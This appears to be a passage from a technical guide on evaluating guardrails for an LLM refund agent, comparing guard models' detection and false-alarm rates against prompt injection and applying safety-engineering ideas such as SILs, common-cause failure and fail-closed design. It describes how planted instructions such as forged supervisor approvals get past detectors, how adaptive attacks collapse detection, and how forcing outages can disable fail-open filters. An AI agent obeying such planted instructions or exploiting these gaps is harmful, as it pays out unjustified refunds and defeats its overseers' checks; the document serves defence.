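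Safety engineers use two coverage measures. One is structural coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Neither measure is a detection rate. DO-178C requires tests to reach every statement at level C and sets stricter conditions at levels B and A, but structural coverage means little for a neural network.

Diagnostic coverage, a term from IEC 61508, is the share of a component's dangerous failures that its automatic self-tests detect. If a pressure sensor's self-test finds nine out of ten of its dangerous faults, its diagnostic coverage is 90%. How often the sensor detects high pressure in the boiler is a separate measure. A guard model with a 90% detection rate has almost no diagnostic coverage of its misses, because it has no internal check that can distinguish a wrong "benign" verdict from a correct one.

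An engineer could also treat the agent's language model as the component and the guardrail as its self-test, which would make the detection rate a kind of diagnostic coverage. But engineers calculate diagnostic coverage from a list of known fault types and how often each occurs, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models with public weights on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

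These figures are accuracy, so they include correct verdicts on harmless prompts. This complicates the comparison because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. Young's other results allow a rough conversion to detection rates. Qwen3Guard gave 49 correct verdicts on the new prompts, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones (29% to 36%), depending on how it did on the ten harmless ones. Its estimated detection rate on the public prompts is about 90%. The drop is therefore about as large as the accuracy figures suggest.

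Granite's small loss is less impressive after the same conversion. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, and it refused about a quarter of the harmless ones. A guard that flagged prompts at random would show no loss on new prompts, so generalisation is a poor main criterion for judging guard models, though Young recommends it.

Granite's results also depend on how the integrator's code handles answers without a readable verdict. Young counts 49.9% of the harmful prompts as correctly blocked and only 12.5% as allowed. The other 37.6% presumably received such answers. In 11.1% of cases, the model answered the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes producing the content it should have blocked. Code that lets a prompt through only when the answer is exactly "safe" would have stopped these prompts too.

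The new set is small, with a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points, and its writers chose attack styles they expected to succeed. All the prompts were single messages in English. For the refund company, the most worrying prompts are the 28 written as ordinary business requests, because the forged note about a supervisor's approval has the same tone. On average, the models missed 87% of these prompts.

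Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B was 54% accurate and flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B was 68% accurate and missed 54% of the harmful ones. The first would overwhelm the refund company's staff with false alarms, and the second would let most attacks through.

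### Why scores on public test sets run high

Qwen3Guard's drop may be due to contamination, meaning its training data included the test prompts or close copies of them. The model would then recognise those prompts without having learned what makes them harmful. Young suspects contamination but can't prove it, because the new prompts also differed in style from the public ones.

Scores can be too high even without shared prompts. Fomin used 18 datasets, containing 105,000 texts in total, to train classifiers and test them in two ways. In the usual test, a classifier is trained on part of every dataset and tested on the rest. In the stricter test, it is tested on a dataset that was left out of training entirely. Fomin measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. For classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B,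 the AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Part of the explanation may be that datasets have recognisable styles. Eleven of the 17 datasets that Fomin used in the stricter test contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can correctly label a text from one of them just by recognising its source. A separate classifier identified the source of a text 96.6% of the time.

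*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports that five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs it studied from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of attacks on agents, and in none of the harmless ones. A simple word-based detector tested on AgentDojo reached an AUC of 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, when trained on a different benchmark.

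A supplier's score on a public test set therefore probably overstates how well the guardrail would perform on the refund company's mail. The company would learn more from even a small test on texts the supplier has never seen.

### One model, different attacks

Detection rates also vary widely with the type of attack. The table shows some of Fomin's results for Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard and a general-purpose model used as a judge. Fomin works for Zenity, a company that secures AI agents.

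| Type of text | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Instructions planted in outside data | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| False alarms on harmless text | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

The third row matters most to the refund company. With a catch rate of 37.3%, Prompt Guard 2 would miss about six of the ten planted instructions a day, far more than the dedication plan allows. Some of these misses may not be errors under Meta's narrow definition, but the company would still pay the refunds.

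The judge's results depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. Fomin tried four wordings, and the detection rate for planted instructions ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless e-mails in one dataset. If the refund company used a judge, it would have to test the wording as it would test a cut-off.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows a similar gap for Llama Guard 3 8B, which flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo. Its false alarm rates were 9% and 10%, respectively. Like Llama Guard 4, it is designed to detect harmful content, not planted instructions.

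Even the format of the text can affect how much a guardrail catches. In Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a guard model called Sentinel caught 82% of the instructions planted in e-mails but 2% of those planted in tables. Another, PIGuard, caught 96% in e-mails and 94% in tables. Mozilla.ai calls PIGuard's performance admirable, but reports that 79% of its alarms in the e-mail test were correct. Given the numbers of harmful and harmless texts in that test, PIGuard must have flagged about 26% of the harmless ones. The harmless texts were prompts from another dataset, not ordinary e-mails, so the rate on customers' mail could be quite different.

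### Harmless documents that change the verdict

Agents often add retrieved documents to a user's question. In principle, a harmless document should not change a guardrail's judgment of whether the question is safe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,795 harmful questions and five models: three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight models. Each model judged every question twice, once alone and once with five passages from Wikipedia.

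On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of the questions, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with a changed verdict for 24% of the questions. About nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong, which implies that its detection rate fell by about 19 percentage points. When the models judged answers instead of questions, 8.4% of the verdicts changed.

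One document caused most of the effect, and more documents added little. Random passages also changed verdicts. Asking the models to reason for longer did not help much, nor did telling them about the added context.

The refund agent retrieves the refund policy before it decides. If the company sends the policy and the customer's e-mail to the guard model as one text, the model could miss attacks that it would catch in the e-mail alone. Checking each text separately adds little overhead, but the guard model then can't catch an attack that is only recognizable when the two texts are read together.

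### Tests on agents' actions

Several studies from 2026 tested guardrails on what agents do rather than on what people write to them. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) evaluated their own company's product on 400 scenarios, each with four language models. Without a guardrail, 10.6% of the runs included an unsafe tool call. Checking each call before it ran reduced this to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise its plan after a block reduced it to 7.1%. The product prevented about a third of the unsafe runs, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. In the financial scenarios, checking only the agent's text coincided with a rise in unsafe runs from 4.5% to 6.5%, a difference of about six runs in 320 that may be due to chance.

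In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three checks on tool calls in 580 scenarios. Most of the team works for Vectara, which sells an agent platform. The checks corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Many of these failures were ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a required tool, and did not involve an attacker.

Fixed rules gave the right verdict on 48% of the realistic actions tested in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), while language models acting as judges were right on 84% to 85%. Yang then wrote more rules, which raised the rules' overall accuracy to 56% but didn't help where harmful and harmless actions look the same.

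Justified and unjustified refunds also look the same. But Yang's rules searched the action itself for suspicious patterns, while the check missing from the refund agent would be a fixed rule that looks up the order.

An agent can also cause harm by leaving something out. For example, the refund agent might pay a justified refund but fail to mark the order as refunded, so the customer can claim again. A filter that looks for forbidden actions has nothing to flag. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 14 models on 240 runs of coding agents, half of which ended with a required safety step missing. The best model found 49% of the missing steps. A guard model that the researchers trained for this found 58%.

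*OSGuard* (2026) reports that one specialised guardrail caught 21% of unsafe actions by agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with suitable instructions, caught 48%.

Changing an agent's tools can make a guardrail worse. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on sequences of tool calls and then hid the tools' names to simulate an entirely new set. The false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. If the refund company bought such a detector and later replaced its payment tool, it would have to test the detector again.

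The results of these studies can't be ranked against each other because one counts unsafe runs prevented, another mistakes corrected, and another missing steps found. Abbasi and colleagues ran the test that most closely matches the refund agent. They tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request, on recorded AgentDojo runs, some of which involve banking. With Llama 3.3, it flagged 90.0% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%.

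### Hosted services

Hosted guardrails are harder to test independently. Young left them out because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. The refund company should therefore read AWS's terms before sending thousands of test attacks to the filter.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages and cultures, includes four hosted services, though not AWS's. OpenAI's service returns a continuous score, while Microsoft's Azure service returns one of eight levels, Lakera's one of five and Google's one of four. This affects any test, because fewer levels leave fewer choices of cut-off. With four levels, an integrator has only three useful cut-offs, and possibly none of them gives an acceptable false alarm rate.

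### False alarms when attacks are rare

A guardrail with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Of the refund agent's 10,000 daily actions, ten are planted instructions and 9,990 are harmless. The guardrail catches nine of the ten, but it also flags 2% of the harmless actions, which is about 200 false alarms a day. Only nine of the roughly 209 daily alarms, or 4.3%, are real. At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend about seven hours a day checking them.

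In general, if r is the share of actions that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

Since r is tiny for the refund agent, the result depends mostly on the false alarm rate, F. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, F would have to be about 0.09%, or nine false alarms a day.

The next table applies the formula to rates from the tests above. The results are only rough estimates, because those tests used other texts and, for AlignmentCheck, counted whole runs instead of single actions.

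| Guardrail | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Missed per day | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 2% | 1 | 200 | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 | 40 | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard | 27.4% | 3.0% | 7.3 | 300 | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (e-mails) | 96% | 26% | 0.4 | 2,600 | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 1 | 1,730 | 0.5% |
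| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 1.2 | 380 | 2.3% |

Prompt Guard 2's alarms are the most likely to be real because it rarely raises one, but it misses more than half of the attacks. PIGuard misses the fewest attacks but would block a quarter of the company's business.

This problem tends not to show up in test reports because their test sets contain so many attacks. In eleven evaluations of detectors for agents, Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. If half of the samples were attacks, 98% of the alarms from the guardrail in the invented example would be correct. In *StepShield* (2026), where 8.1% of the runs in a test set were rogue, 60% of the best monitor's alarms were correct, though its false alarm rate was 5.6%. In the refund agent, fewer than 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

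The choice of harmless samples also affects the results. For one detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study, at an attack rate of 2%, 11.7% of alarms were real when the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they resembled attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends estimating false alarms from the harmless traffic of the system that will use the detector.

It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of actions. Suppose 500 of the refund company's daily actions involve refunds, including all ten planted instructions. If the guardrail checked only those 500, it would miss as many attacks as before but raise about ten false alarms a day instead of 200. Nearly half of its alarms would be real.

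### Comparison with safety integrity levels

The table shows both IEC 61508 scales in full, one for safety functions that act at most once a year and one for those that act more often.

| Level | Rare demands: probability of failure on demand | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit for frequent demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 11 years |
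| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | 11,400 years |

The two scales roughly agree for a function that faces one demand a year. If it fails on one demand in ten, it fails once in ten years, or about 0.00001 times an hour, which is the limit for SIL 1 on both scales.

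On the scale for rare demands, SIL 1 requires a failure probability below 0.1, so a guardrail with a 90% detection rate just misses it. But the refund agent belongs on the hourly scale, where one miss a day is about 0.04 failures an hour, around 4,000 times the SIL 1 limit. To get below that limit, the guardrail could miss at most one planted instruction in about 42,000, or a detection rate of about 99.998%.

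This comparison shows how far guard models fall short of what safety engineers usually mean by reliability, but the company can't use it to claim a SIL. A SIL applies to a complete safety function, which for the refund agent also includes the code that holds the payment and any check against the order. Those parts might stop most of the refunds that the guard model lets through.

The hourly limits also apply mainly to random hardware failures. IEC 61508 handles design mistakes through rules about how engineers develop and check a system. A guard model's miss is more like a design mistake, because a classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 will misjudge a text every time if it misjudges it once. A very low hourly failure rate would therefore not be enough to earn a guard model a SIL.

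Under the standard, engineers are supposed to work out the required SIL from the harm a failure can do. Nobody gets hurt when the company pays a refund by mistake, so it may reasonably decide that it doesn't need a SIL, but it still has to decide how much money it can afford to lose.

If the agent can pay up to 50 euros without approval, the 365 misses a year could lose the company up to 18,250 euros. Raising the limit to 500 euros increases that to 182,500 euros. The company could lose the same amount with the old limit and no guardrail, when all 3,650 planted instructions could get through. In the worst case, raising the limit cancels the whole benefit of a guardrail that catches 90% of attacks.

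### Building a private test set

None of the published tests used the refund company's mail, tools or settings, so the company needs its own test. Staff can start from the safety function and list the ways a text could lead the agent to pay an unjustified refund. The text might be in the body of an e-mail, an attachment, a retrieved document or a note on the order. It might contain an explicit instruction, or just a false statement that a supervisor has approved the refund. Staff then write examples of each in English and Polish, in short and long messages, and in every file format the company accepts.

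The harmless part should be mostly real customer mail, with any attacks removed, because the company wants to know how often the guardrail will interrupt ordinary business. Staff should also collect harmless messages that look suspicious, such as "please ignore my last e-mail, I found the receipt". They should keep these in a separate group, because mixing in many of them would inflate the measured false alarm rate.

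The company needs separate texts for choosing the cut-off and for the final measurement. Fomin's results suggest separating them by source instead of at random. If five employees write the attacks, the company could choose the cut-off using four employees' texts and keep the fifth's for the final measurement. If the same people's texts appear in both sets, the cut-off may suit their habits, making the guardrail look better than it is.

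Every test should go through the whole chain, including the code that opens attachments and splits long threads, with the settings used in normal operation. If the guardrail is a judge model, one run may not be enough. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* describes three runs of the judge model FlowJudge on the same tool calls. Each run had a detection rate of 52%, but the runs often flagged different calls as faulty.

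The set of attacks also has to be large enough. If a guardrail misses ten of 100 attacks, its true miss rate could be from about 5% to 18%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, it can miss at most four of the 100. The dedication plan sets the limit separately for each combination of language and format, so two languages and four formats would require 800 attacks, at 100 each. Since that is a lot to write, the company could start with the combinations that customers use most.

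The company should keep the test texts private. If it published them, a supplier could train on them, perhaps without noticing, and later scores would mean little. The company also loses control of any texts it sends to the hosted filter, so it makes sense to hold some back for later tests.

Even a good private test set can't measure how many attacks will arrive. The company's figure of ten attacks a day is an estimate from other records, and if the true number were 50, the same guardrail would miss five a day. The set also can't measure the detection rate for kinds of attack that nobody at the company thought of.

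The biggest gap in these tests is that they don't measure resistance to attackers who study the defence and adapt to it. Fomin points out that this is true even of the stricter test, which uses a dataset the classifier has never seen, and cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. When Abbasi and colleagues made one simple change to the attackers' text, the detection rate of one of their detectors fell from 77% to 3%, though they didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have fooled the agent.

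## Designing the agent so that a guardrail's failure does less harm

Tests can't predict how well a guard model will do against attackers who adapt to it, so the refund company needs to know what it would lose if the model missed every attack, and how to reduce that loss. Plant engineers routinely work this way, counting the other protection already in place and grading a safety function only for the risk that remains. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) reports that, of 300 safety functions on a fairly typical offshore gas platform, one needed SIL 2, 18 needed SIL 1, and the other 281 needed no SIL.

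### Separating the code that pays

Partitioning means isolating the parts of a system so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. IEC 61508 gives developers a strong reason to do it, because they must treat a whole program as belonging to the highest SIL of any safety function in it, unless they can show that the functions are independent. Ordinary code that shares a program with a safety function counts as safety-related too. The 61508 Association tells assessors to look for separation of memory, processor time, input and output, and the operating system's own data structures.

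Aviation has a similar rule in DO-178C. Each partition can have its own software level, but the software that separates the partitions needs at least the highest level among them.

Suppose the refund company writes its missing order check and puts it in the same program as the agent, the guardrail library and the code that opens attachments. A damaged spreadsheet could then use up the program's memory just before the check runs. Under the rule, the company would have to hold all of that code to the same standard as the order check, including every package the library depends on. If it puts the check in the payment service instead, the agent can only send a request, and the company has to assure a few hundred lines rather than perhaps a few hundred thousand.

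A separate program isn't enough if the agent holds a password that lets it change the payment service's settings. The agent's credentials should allow it to request a refund but not raise a limit or pay by another route.

### Combining weak components

IEC 61508 also lets developers combine components to reach a higher grade than any of them has alone. Two components with systematic capability 1 can together count as capability 2 if they are sufficiently independent and the safety function fails only when both have a fault. The gain is at most one grade, however many components the developer adds. The first edition of IEC 61511, the process-industry standard (IEC, 2003), gives the example of a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system that together meet a SIL 3 requirement.

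Two guard models can't benefit from this rule because it starts at capability 1, and neither Prompt Guard 2 nor Amazon's hosted filter has a capability grade.

### What counts as a protection layer

Process plants use a less strict method, layer of protection analysis, which counts some of the protection that ordinary equipment provides. A team estimates how often the cause of one accident scenario occurs, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails. If a pump fails once every ten years and two layers each fail one time in ten, the accident should happen once every 1,000 years.

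The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so engineers traditionally apply four tests before they count a layer. The layer must be specific, meaning it can detect and stop this particular event. It must be independent of the cause and of the other layers. It must also be dependable, meaning it reduces the risk by a known amount, and auditable, so somebody can check it regularly. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' current glossary entry, *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, lists seven attributes, including access security and management of change.

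The table applies the four tests to the refund agent. The event is a planted instruction that leads to an unjustified refund.

| Test | Guard model | Hosted filter | Order check in the payment service | Staff approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Partly, since it looks for attempts to override instructions | Partly, for the same reason | Yes | Yes, if staff know what to look for |
| Independent | Doubtful, since the hosted filter may miss the same attacks | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, if the agent cannot change it | Only if staff see the order itself, not the agent's summary |
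| Dependable | Only for attacks like those in the company's test | Only for attacks like those in the company's test | Yes, for facts in the order record | Up to a point |
| Auditable | Yes, because the file stays the same | With difficulty, because it has no version label | Yes | Yes, with test cases among the real ones |

A strict analyst would probably count only the order check and perhaps the staff. That may undervalue the guard models. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* describes the same difficulty in process plants, where many layers share a component. Treating such layers as independent may overstate their protection, but ignoring them leaves out protection they do provide.

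### A cap on credit

The first layer around a chemical process is its ordinary control system, which keeps temperatures and flows where they should be. Engineers often program it to prevent accidents too, even though it wasn't built to a safety standard. IEC 61511 lets them count this as a protection layer but limits how much risk reduction they can claim for it.

Clause 9.3.2 of the current edition sets the limit at a tenfold reduction in risk. Kenexis, a safety consultancy whose president, Ed Marszal, sits on one of the standard's committees, reads out and explains the clause in a January 2025 podcast. The rule was worded slightly differently in the 2003 edition, where clause 9.4.2 required the reduction to be below 10. That edition also said that a control system credited with more than 10 has to meet the standard's own design requirements. Ten is the maximum, so engineers still have to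 document the layer, test it, and show that it achieves the reduction they claim.

The current edition also limits how many times a team can count the same control system in one scenario. Marszal's example is a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system may be involved three times: its flow control fails and starts the problem, it sounds an alarm for the operator, and it turns the burner down automatically. The standard lets the team count only two of these. The team can count one protective layer that runs through the control system if that system caused the problem, or two if something else did, such as a broken pump.

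Strict independence would allow only one protection layer in the control system, but the committee considered that too restrictive. Kenexis reports that detailed calculations support the compromise of allowing two. Two layers that share only the control system's processor can together reduce risk a hundredfold, but the shared processor prevents a thousandfold reduction.

A similar cap might apply to any guardrail that comes without a safety manual and supporting evidence. The refund company would then plan for at least 365 successful attacks a year out of 3,650, even if the supplier advertised a 99% detection rate. Two such guardrails could be credited with at most a hundredfold reduction in successful attacks, and a third would add no credit. A weak guardrail would get less credit than the cap allows. Prompt Guard 2, for example, reduces successful attacks by a factor of only 1.6 at the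 37.3% detection rate that Fomin measured for planted instructions.

The rule about causes would exclude a popular arrangement in which developers have the agent's own language model review the action the agent is about to take. If a planted instruction has already fooled that model, the same component is both the cause of the problem and the protection against it. Kenexis similarly argues that if a flow sensor's failure started a problem, nobody can expect the sensor to start working again in time to stop it.

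There is no special reason to use the number ten for guardrails. Engineers have decades of experience with control systems, and those systems don't face attackers looking for weak points, so a tenfold credit may be too generous for a guard model under attack. A company whose own tests show a 98% detection rate could complain that the cap credits its guardrail with only a fifth of the measured risk reduction. The cap would probably be most useful during planning, because it would force developers to look for the rest of the protection elsewhere.

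### A simple monitor for a complex component

When engineers need a component that is too complex to verify, they often add a simpler one that monitors it and can overrule it to keep the system safe. Lui Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The aircraft has a sophisticated flight controller written for it and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller has to keep the aircraft within conditions that the simpler one can handle.

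In robotics, "shielding" applies the same idea by using a layer outside a robot's trained controller to prevent particular actions. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes this method and a trade-off between guardrails that cover many kinds of behaviour weakly and those that cover a few kinds strongly.

The safety argument in these designs depends on the simple part, which people can read and test thoroughly. A third-party guard model, however, is a trained network like the opaque language model it checks, and the company that built it doesn't share its records. Ramnauth and colleagues note that many of the checks in guardrail libraries are "learned and error-prone". Prompt Guard 2 is much smaller than the agent's model, but it still isn't simple, because nobody can review its weights.

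Fixed rules can't fully replace a guard model, but they can work well alongside one. Yang tested fixed rules on 630 actions, mostly of kinds the rules handle well, and they missed 6.1% of the dangerous ones. Adding a language model that could flag an action only when it was confident reduced the misses to 0.9%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 2.1%.

The company needs a model to judge whether an e-mail is meant to manipulate the refund agent, but a few lines of code can check a database to see whether the warehouse has received the returned goods. The more refunds the company can decide on facts like this, the less it matters if the guard model misjudges an e-mail.

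### Two guardrails that miss the same attacks

The company already pays for a second guardrail, so it may hope that one catches what the other misses. Suppose each misses 10% of planted instructions. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of planted instructions get past both, or about 37 attacks a year.

Now suppose that half of each guardrail's misses have a cause that affects both guardrails, such as an attachment that neither can read. Both then miss the same 5% of attacks. Each guardrail's other misses, another 5% of attacks, overlap only by chance, which adds about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Both guardrails therefore miss about 5.25% of attacks, or 192 a year.

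Engineers use this calculation for redundant equipment. They call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor, written β. For a miss rate p:

share missed by both ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Attacks missed by both | Missed per year | Improvement over one guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 37 | 10 times |
| 10% | 1.8% | 66 | 5.5 times |
| 20% | 2.6% | 96 | 3.8 times |
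| 50% | 5.25% | 192 | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 10% | 365 | None |

Even a small shared fraction takes away much of the benefit. At a β of 50%, retraining both models until they had no separate misses would only reduce the joint rate from 5.25% to 5%. A second guardrail also adds false alarms. If each guardrail flags a different 2% of the harmless actions, staff have to review about 400 false alarms a day instead of 200.

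The common cause may lie outside the guardrails. In a chemical plant, two flow sensors with separate connections to a pipe can both clog, because the same fluid runs past them. The refund company's two guardrails similarly depend on shared software. The same code opens attachments and cuts long threads into segments for both, and the same library calls them. IEC 61511 requires an assessment of such causes, and Kenexis lists what the assessment can cover, including networks, program databases, engineering tools and the switches that operators use to bypass a safety function.

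A second copy of the same guard model helps if the first crashes, but it will miss nearly everything the first misses (a β close to 100%), because both give the same result on the same text. *Layered Defenses for Safety Critical* (2014) counts even a pair of processors that check each other as a single point of failure, because both may run the same faulty software.

### Separately written programs that fail together

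Guardrails from different suppliers may still fail together. Nuclear engineers had to consider shared failures when they replaced analogue protection systems with computers. They could usually assume that analogue channels failed together because of a slow process such as corrosion, which leaves time to notice. NRC's *NUREG/CR-6303* explains that this assumption does not hold for software, and gives a method for finding the points where neither diversity nor another line of defence compensates for a shared failure.

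In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs. Twenty-three versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. This was far more than independent failures would produce, and they rejected independence with 99% confidence.

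The students wrote only one kind of program, so nobody should carry the numbers over to guard models. There is a more general reason to expect the same pattern, which Eckhardt and Lee set out in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. If p is the average miss rate of two unrelated components:

share missed by both = p² + the variance of the miss rate across inputs

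Suppose 90% of planted instructions are easy to detect and 10% are hard. A typical guard model misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Two such models with nothing in common would both miss 6.8% of all attacks (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²), which is worse than in the example with a β of 50%.

Some kinds of harmful prompts get past almost any pair of guardrails most of the time. In Young's tests, guardrails missed an average of 87% of harmful prompts written as business requests. Two guardrails that each miss 87% can together catch at most 26%, even if they never catch the same prompt.

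General-purpose language models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study doesn't give a joint miss rate for guardrails, but it is a reason not to assume that judge models from different companies will miss different things.

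### Measuring the joint miss rate

A company can't tell from suppliers' separate figures how often two guardrails miss the same attack. If each misses 10%, the share missed by both could be anything from zero to 10%. To find out, the company has to run the same attacks through both and record the two verdicts for each text. Here is an invented result for 400 attacks.

| | Filter catches | Filter misses | Total |
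|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model catches | 341 | 19 | 360 |
| Guard model misses | 19 | 21 | 40 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

If the guard model and the filter missed attacks independently, about four attacks would get past both. Here 21 do, or 5.25%, and with a sample of this size the true rate could be roughly 3% to 8%. The filter caught fewer than half of the 40 attacks that the guard model missed, which is the most useful figure in the table (second row).

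The company can also use that row to choose a second guardrail. Suppose another product misses 30% of all attacks but catches 32 of the 40 that the guard model missed. Only eight attacks, or 2% of the total, would get past both. As long as its false alarms were tolerable, this product would be a better second guardrail than one that scored higher overall but caught fewer of those 40.

Staff should then read the 21 texts that got through. If nine were in attachments that the company's code never opened, the company can fix the common cause itself. If most were polite requests with a false story, a third guard model will probably miss them too, and the order check is a better use of the money.

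A small test can easily fail to reveal that two guardrails miss the same attacks. Even if no attack in a set of 100 gets past both, the true rate of joint misses could be 3%. As with service history, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attacks without a joint miss.

### When a guardrail does not answer

Besides giving a wrong verdict, a guardrail may give none because it is too slow, is overloaded, returns something unreadable, or has stopped working. The agent then either goes ahead without the check (failing open) or stops (failing closed).

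Some hosted services fail open. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, Azure OpenAI completed requests unfiltered if its content filter was down or couldn't finish in time. The response then included an error message in the filter results, but the integrator's code had to look for it. Google described similar behaviour for its hosted filter, Model Armor, when customers use it through the Vertex AI platform. If Vertex AI can't reach the filter, it skips the check and processes the request.

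Amazon's newer interface returns only scores, so the integrator's own code determines what happens when a call fails. That code may fail open by accident, for example if it catches the error, logs it and continues.

Suppliers have an understandable reason to fail open. Most of their customers run chatbots, and a filter outage that silenced every chatbot would annoy far more people than a few unfiltered replies would. But when an agent pays out money, letting it act unchecked during an outage may do more harm than stopping it.

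When a dangerous fault is found in a component that has no backup, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 allows the operator either to bring the plant to a safe state or to repair the component within a set time while other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the component did. Under that rule, the refund company could keep paying refunds during a filter outage only if an equally effective measure, such as a staff check of each refund, replaced the filter.

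| Failure | How it can let a payment through | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The code stops waiting and continues | Hold the refund and try again later |
| Overload | The service rejects the call, or the code skips checks to keep up | Put refunds in a queue; never skip a check |
| Unreadable verdict | The code looks only for "unsafe" | Accept only an exact permitted answer |
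| Outage | The platform bypasses the filter | Look for the filter's result in every response, and hold the refund if it is missing |

The refund agent could go on answering questions and drafting replies while its refund tool is off. Many operators of fired heaters also avoid a full shutdown, because restarting a heater takes a long time and can spoil the product. They program the control system to turn the burner down to a small flame when the flow drops, and then to wait for the flow to come back.

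If the filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or just under nine hours a year, and the agent handles 500 refunds a day, about 183 refunds a year would be held. Checking them all by hand at two minutes each would take staff about six hours a year, and most could wait until the filter came back.

If the agent failed open instead, about four planted instructions a year would arrive during outages. With a 50-euro limit on automatic refunds, they could cost the company about 180 euros a year. On these figures, the two policies cost about the same, and a company might reasonably choose to fail open so that its customers don't have to wait.

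But this assumes that outages and attacks coincide only by chance. An attacker may be able to cause an outage by sending thousands of long e-mails or an attachment that takes minutes to process. If the agent fails open, the attacker can switch off the guardrail and then send the planted instructions. If it fails closed, the same attack delays refunds but doesn't pay anyone. That is a good reason to fail closed even when ordinary outages are rare and do little harm.

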